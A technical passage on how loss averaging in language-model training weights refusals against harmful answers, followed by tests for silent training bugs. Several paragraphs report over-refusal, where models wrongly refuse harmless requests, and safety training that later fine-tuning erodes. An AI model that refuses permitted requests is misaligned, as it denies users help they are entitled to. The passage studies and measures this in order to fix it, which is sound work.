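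The wording of refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety responses that contained a refusal statement, a reason why the request is harmful, or both. Models trained on statements wrongly refused more harmless requests than models trained only on reasons, and the two were comparably safe on harmful requests. The reasons were longer on average, but even when they were cut to one sentence, models trained on them answered far more harmless requests than models trained on bare statements, across four model families. Responses with both parts were the longest, yet they led to nearly as many false refusals as statements alone. Length alone therefore can't explain the difference, and putting extra weight on stock refusal phrases looks like a risky way to strengthen safety training.

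Safety training may also survive later fine-tuning better when the responses are written for each request. Zhang and colleagues, who had measured the gradients of stock refusals, trained Mistral-7B on either fixed refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful, then fine-tuned it on ordinary data. The ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from 23.9% to 86.5% with fixed refusals, and from 10.5% to 70.1% with explanations. The divisor may have contributed to this difference. Under the token mean, replacing the 30-token refusals in the example at the start of this section with 300-token explanations would raise their share of the loss from 0.33% to 3.2%. A fair comparison would give both kinds of response the same total weight.

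### Refusals and harmful answers in reinforcement learning

In preference optimization, a short refusal paired with a long harmful answer leaves most of the DPO margin to the rejected side, as shown earlier. In reinforcement learning, the effect of length depends on the sign of the advantage. Suppose a model gives two responses to a harmful request, a refusal of 30 tokens and a harmful answer of 1,000. With a constant normalizer of 2,000, the weight of each token, in ten-thousandths, is:

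| Response | Advantage | Sequence mean | Token mean | Constant normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +1 | +167 | +9.7 | +2.5 |
| Refusal | −1 | −167 | −9.7 | −2.5 |
| Harmful answer | +1 | +5 | +9.7 | +2.5 |
| Harmful answer | −1 | −5 | −9.7 | −2.5 |

If the grader rewards the refusal and penalizes the harmful answer, every divisor moves the model toward refusing. With the sequence mean, nearly all of the push on the first token comes from the refusal, while with the other two divisors, half comes from each response. If the grader mistakenly rewards the harmful answer and penalizes the refusal, every divisor moves the model toward the harmful answer.

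The divisors affect the balance between the two responses differently when both advantages have the same sign. Suppose the group also contains a response that declines politely and offers safe help, and the grader scores it far above the other two. The curt refusal and the harmful answer then both have negative advantages. The sequence mean pushes down the probability of the refusal's first token 33 times as strongly as that of the harmful answer's first token, so the harmful answer becomes more likely relative to the refusal. The token mean or a constant normalizer pushes both first tokens down equally, which leaves their balance unchanged if they were equally likely to begin with. When both advantages are positive, for instance because the grader missed the harm, the sequence mean favors the refusal.

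The same thing happens with harmless but difficult questions. If the grader marks both a 30-token refusal and a 1,000-token wrong answer as failures, the sequence mean discourages the refusal far more than the wrong answer. This is the length bias described earlier, which *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives for GRPO. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning, uses the token mean so that long responses don't get a weaker training signal.

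The divisor stops mattering once the model refuses a harmful request every time, because all the responses in the group then get the same reward and their advantages are zero. Qi and colleagues suggest this is one reason safety training stays shallow, since a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the beginning of a harmful answer and so is never penalized for continuing one.

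Over-refusal can also grow during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to length. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sampling eight responses per prompt. On harmful prompts, they deliberately gave one reward for harmful reasoning and another for a safe final answer after it. The answers became safe early, while the reasoning kept changing, and the model became less helpful on harmless requests. The researchers attribute this to the two rewards improving at different speeds. A rising refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show that a program has the wrong divisor.

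## Tests that reveal a broken assumption

A falling loss shows only that the model is getting better at predicting the tokens it receives, with whatever weights the program gives them. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training programs before long runs. In September and October 2026, they used it to find 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, 32 of which raised no error. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence that the code is correct. The faulty SFT baselines that Limozin and colleagues corrected had looked plausible enough for several groups to publish comparisons against them.

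Loss curves are slow to reveal errors, too. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied a bug in how a program split word embeddings across GPUs. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% from that of a correct run. Comparing the internal values of a single step with those of a one-GPU run exposed the bug in 54 seconds.

In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) built a library that checks a model on one batch, and found that such checks could catch only 3 of 18 documented silent training errors. Most of the tests below need about as little compute, but they have to run the real training program.

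### Split one batch in different ways

The layout test needs a fixed batch of responses with very different numbers of loss tokens, such as 5, 20, 150, 900 and 3,000, plus one example with none. The test runs this batch four times from the same starting weights, with dropout and gradient clipping off: as one micro-batch on one GPU, with one example per micro-batch, across several ranks, and across several ranks with several micro-batches each. All four runs should give the same gradient. Daniel and Michael Han's comparison of splits was a simpler version of this test.

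Comparing the loss isn't enough, because a mean of means can print the right loss and still have the wrong gradient. The size of the gradient isn't enough either, since two gradients can be equally long and point in different directions. The tests in VeOmni, a training framework, compare the loss and the gradient's length with a default tolerance of 1%. Limozin and colleagues' averaging error had no visible effect on gradient length, so a test like this might have missed it. A better measure is the relative error

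s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g_ref is the gradient from the undivided batch and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Take the 20-token and the 1,980-token response from earlier, and suppose their average gradients are equally long and at right angles. Giving each response half the weight then produces an s of 0.70. Rounding a number to bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.4%.

Some difference is normal because each layout adds numbers in a different order. A fixed tolerance works poorly because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and programs mix number formats. Jiang and colleagues run the correct program twice, the second time with inputs changed by about one rounding error, and use the resulting difference as a baseline. In their examples, bugs caused errors about 100 times the rounding unit of bfloat16, while correct programs stayed close to one unit. Wen and colleagues measure s between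 two identical runs, and again between a bfloat16 and a 32-bit run of the reference. A group of layers fails if its s is more than four times the larger of these two values. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic also helps, because it shrinks differences caused by rounding but not those caused by a weighting error.

A test built from random blocks of 512 tokens can't expose a mean of means, because test data of equal length always pass. Temporarily restoring the old averaging and rerunning the test shows whether it can fail. Wen and colleagues do this with their own checks when a tolerance might hide a fault, and they never count an unfinished comparison as a pass.

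The DeepSpeed bugs suggest two more precautions. One is to read the gradient where the optimizer receives it, because the GPU's copy was correct when the optimizer's copy was wrong. The other is to run at least two updates, because DeepSpeed's micro-batch counter once behaved differently after the first update.

Tests for reinforcement learning should use fixed advantages of both signs. A feature request, verl's *[FR] Tests for gradient accumulation* (2025), proposes comparing the loss with and without accumulation in every averaging mode. Tests for DPO should use micro-batches with different numbers of pairs. Mixture-of-experts models may need their balancing loss turned off for the test, because many programs compute it separately for each micro-batch.

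Comparing layouts does not reveal an error that is the same in every layout. A program that computes a sequence mean gives identical gradients in all four runs, even if its manual specifies a token mean. The remedy is to calculate the loss once independently, by summing the token losses in 32-bit arithmetic and dividing by a separate count of the loss tokens. Wen and colleagues include this calculation among their checks.

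### Print the loss tokens

The mask test uses about twenty real examples from each data source, after the program has applied the template, truncated, packed and padded them. Inside the loss function, the test selects the targets that count toward the loss, turns them back into text and prints them with their token IDs. In the "Dark blue" example, the output should be "Dark", "blue" and the end marker. The test runs inside the loss function because a library may shift the labels after the data code has finished.

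A person reading the output can spot user questions, tool results, a missing first word or a missing end marker. Printing the start of the whole row also shows doubled beginning markers. Lambert's *Lecture 4* lists a related bug in which PPO code places the reward in the last column of the row instead of on the last generated token. If the row ends in padding, the mask then removes the reward, so printing the reward's position is also useful.

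Twenty examples won't reveal a fault that affects one row in a thousand. For each data source, the program should therefore count the loss tokens, the rows with no loss tokens, and the rows with no end marker. Wen and colleagues go further. They compare every row's tokens and labels with a version built from the model's official template and tokenizer, and accept only exact matches. This comparison can't reveal a fault in the official template, and the developers still have to decide whether to train on text such as tool output.

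Reading the text also doesn't show whether the model was trained on the markers in it. A script in NVIDIA's *Add New Models* looks for tokens with embeddings close to zero, a sign that they may be untrained. It found 1,039 among the 131,072 in the base model Nemotron-H-8B. Developers can compare those tokens with the markers in their template.

### Compare an example alone and in a pack

The packing test uses two examples. The first states an invented fact, such as "The code for the blue door is 7142", and the second asks for the code and answers "7142". The test compares the probability of each answer token when the second example is alone with its probability when the second example follows the first in a pack. The probabilities should agree within rounding. If attention crosses the boundary between the examples, the answer becomes far more likely in the pack.

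A stricter version replaces the first example with another of the same length and checks that the results for the second don't change. Because the shapes stay the same, the program will usually run the same kernels, so even small differences are suspicious. Gwardys uses this kind of substitution on ordinary batches, where it exposed an image model whose predictions depended on the other images in the batch and several Hugging Face models that ignored their attention mask. A similar test for padding adds 100 padding tokens on the left and compares the probabilities again.

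The order of examples in a pack matters, because a next-token model doesn't use later examples when it processes the first one, so the first always passes. Row length matters too, because newer kinds of layer may switch to different code for long rows. Wen and colleagues therefore choose test rows from each range of lengths that has its own code. They also compare the gradients of packed rows with those of a reference that processes each document alone.

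Developers should repeat the test after any change to how the program computes probabilities. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* describes an option that saves memory by never storing the full table of scores. Users have to turn off packing when they use this option, because the code shifts the labels across the whole row and would mix tokens from neighboring examples.

Even when the model assigns the same probabilities to the tokens in each layout, the loss may weight conversations differently. Developers can run the layout test on packed rows to check that a long conversation in its own pack doesn't outweigh ten short ones in another.

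### Add up the weight of each source

A weight audit records three figures for each data source: its share of the examples, its share of the loss tokens, and its share of the weight that the program actually applies. Automatic differentiation can supply the last one, because the derivative of the final loss with respect to one token's loss is that token's weight:

```
keep the gradient of token_loss
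run the backward pass
weight = absolute value of token_loss.grad

for each source:
    add up weight over the tokens from that source
```

The sums should cover all ranks and about a hundred updates. For the refusals in the earlier mixture, the audit should give 0.33% under the token mean and 10% under the sequence mean. A result of 1.5% would suggest that the code takes the token mean of each micro-batch and then averages those means, with two examples per micro-batch.

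For DPO and reinforcement learning, the test should measure each token's weight as the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's log-probability, which accounts for the margin, the advantage and any clipping. It should total positive and negative weights separately, because they would cancel in a balanced group.

The audit also reveals settings that have no effect. NeMo RL has a switch between the token mean and the sequence mean, but according to NVIDIA it applies only to the policy-gradient losses, and SFT always uses the token mean. Changing the switch in an SFT configuration causes no error and no change in the weights. In GRPO the switch works, and it changes the scale of the logged loss, so loss curves from before and after the switch is changed aren't comparable.

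Recording the total number of loss tokens in each update shows whether that number is steady. It doesn't measure differences in gradient size, such as the large initial gradients from stock refusals.

### Compare the sampler with the trainer

Before the first update, the sampler and the trainer hold the same weights and should give the same probabilities. For the probability test, let the sampler generate responses and report the log-probability of each token. First check that the trainer receives identical token IDs, then have it compute its own log-probabilities. NVIDIA's metric for NeMo RL, called token_mult_prob_error, is

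(1/n) × Σ exp(|log p_trainer − log p_sampler|)

over the n generated tokens. Each term is the factor by which the two programs disagree, so 1.0 is a perfect match. NVIDIA investigates values above 1.05 when both programs use the same precision. Its guide recommends responses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32, and repeated runs both with random sampling and with the most likely token each time.

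The limit seems reasonable. In the Hugging Face experiment where the model failed to learn, the precision gap averaged 0.076 in log-probability. That alone implies a value of at least 1.08, so the test would probably have flagged the problem before training began.

Because the metric is an average, it can stay close to 1 even when a few tokens differ greatly. If 2% of the tokens differ by a factor of 3 and the rest match exactly, the metric is 1.04. NVIDIA reports an extreme token with a log-probability of −5 in the sampler and −15 in the trainer, a factor of about 22,000. One such token among a million that otherwise match exactly would raise the metric only to 1.02. Developers should also log the largest factor and the share of tokens beyond the clipping limit.

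The metric also covers only tokens that the sampler picked, so it can't reveal a token that the sampler never produces. NVIDIA suggests a stricter version that also draws responses from the trainer, though NVIDIA's own tests don't use it. The metric can be exactly 1.0 even if the sampler draws at a temperature of 0.7 but both programs report probabilities without applying that temperature. Sampling one prompt a thousand times and counting the first tokens would expose this mismatch.

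Tests for agents need a second turn, in which the sampler's output becomes part of the next prompt. When NVIDIA tried this with vLLM 0.14.0, 2,047 of the 2,048 log-probabilities in the second turn were undefined.

The trainer should also compute the same probabilities each time it processes the same tokens with the same weights. Lambert points out that with a single update per batch, the ratio between new and old probabilities is always 1 and clipping never happens. This holds when the trainer computes both probabilities, and any clipping then indicates a fault. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose ratio differed from 1 because the program used different batch sizes to compute the two probabilities. Using the same batch size for both returned the ratio to 1 and removed the accuracy problem. With several updates per batch, a ratio that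 stays at 1 suggests that the program is reusing stored probabilities as the current ones. As a rough guide, Lambert considers clipping healthy if it affects 5% to 30% of tokens, and unhealthy if it affects none or more than half.

During training, a steep rise in NVIDIA's metric past 1.01 or 1.02 usually means there is a problem with how the weights are being updated. Isolated spikes are acceptable if the metric quickly returns to about 1.0, but frequent ones can indicate a bug in the sampler. NVIDIA also tracks the KL divergence, another measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and accepts values below 0.001. The reward can't replace these measures, because some runs in NVIDIA's tests with Qwen3-4B had abnormal values of the metric but normal reward and validation accuracy.

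### Train in two codebases

A cross-framework test uses two independently written programs to train the same model on the same data in the same order. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) orders the comparison in four levels, so that a failure at one level explains failures at later ones. The programs must first report the same loss for the untrained model, then hold the same parameters after loading it, and then produce the same tokens, loss boundary and truncation for each record. The fourth level compares training itself, using the loss on held-out data at 42 points and the distribution of gradient lengths. Even if these match, the two models may behave differently, because many models have the same average loss.

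Comparing a few updates in detail takes less compute than two full runs. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) checks a new program against llm.c, an independent implementation of GPT-2. It compares the activations, the loss, all 148 parameter gradients and ten optimizer steps, because the loss can match when the gradients are wrong, and both can match when the optimizer is wrong. It also scores OpenAI's released GPT-2 with its own benchmark code first, so that a difference in scoring isn't mistaken for a training error.

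The runs being compared also have to use the same settings. Limozin and colleagues ran their comparison on a single machine because the number of machines affected the reported gradient norm.

This test can find errors that nobody thought to look for, but only if the programs don't share them. OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and early versions of verl all averaged the loss incorrectly, so the results from any two of them could have matched and both been wrong.

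### Test refusals in both directions

After any change to the loss, the micro-batch size, the packing or the number of GPUs, developers should measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones that sound dangerous. They should train the old and new versions on the same data, with several random seeds each. If the model now complies with more harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones, refusals probably have less weight in the loss than before. The opposite pattern suggests they have more. If both rates get worse, a broken mask or template is a more likely cause.

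Small test sets miss small changes. With 300 harmful prompts and a 3% rate of harmful answers, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 5%. Logging the probability that the model opens with a refusal, on a fixed set of prompts, is a finer measure that can detect a shift before any answer changes. It doesn't replace reading the full answers, because a model can start with an apology and then comply.

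### Which test checks which assumption

| Test | Pretraining assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Every micro-batch and rank has the same number of loss tokens | Errors that are the same in every layout |
| Mask | Every token is a target | Wrong weights on the right tokens; rare faulty rows |
| Packing and padding | Every sequence has the same length and fills its row | Wrong weights between packs |
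| Weight audit | Every token has the same weight; each update covers a steady number of tokens | Differences in gradient size |
| Probability | The data do not depend on probabilities that the model computes | Tokens the sampler never picks; a temperature missing from both reports |
| Cross-framework | All of the above | Errors that both programs share |
| Refusal and over-refusal | None directly; it measures the effect on safety behavior | The cause of a change; small changes |
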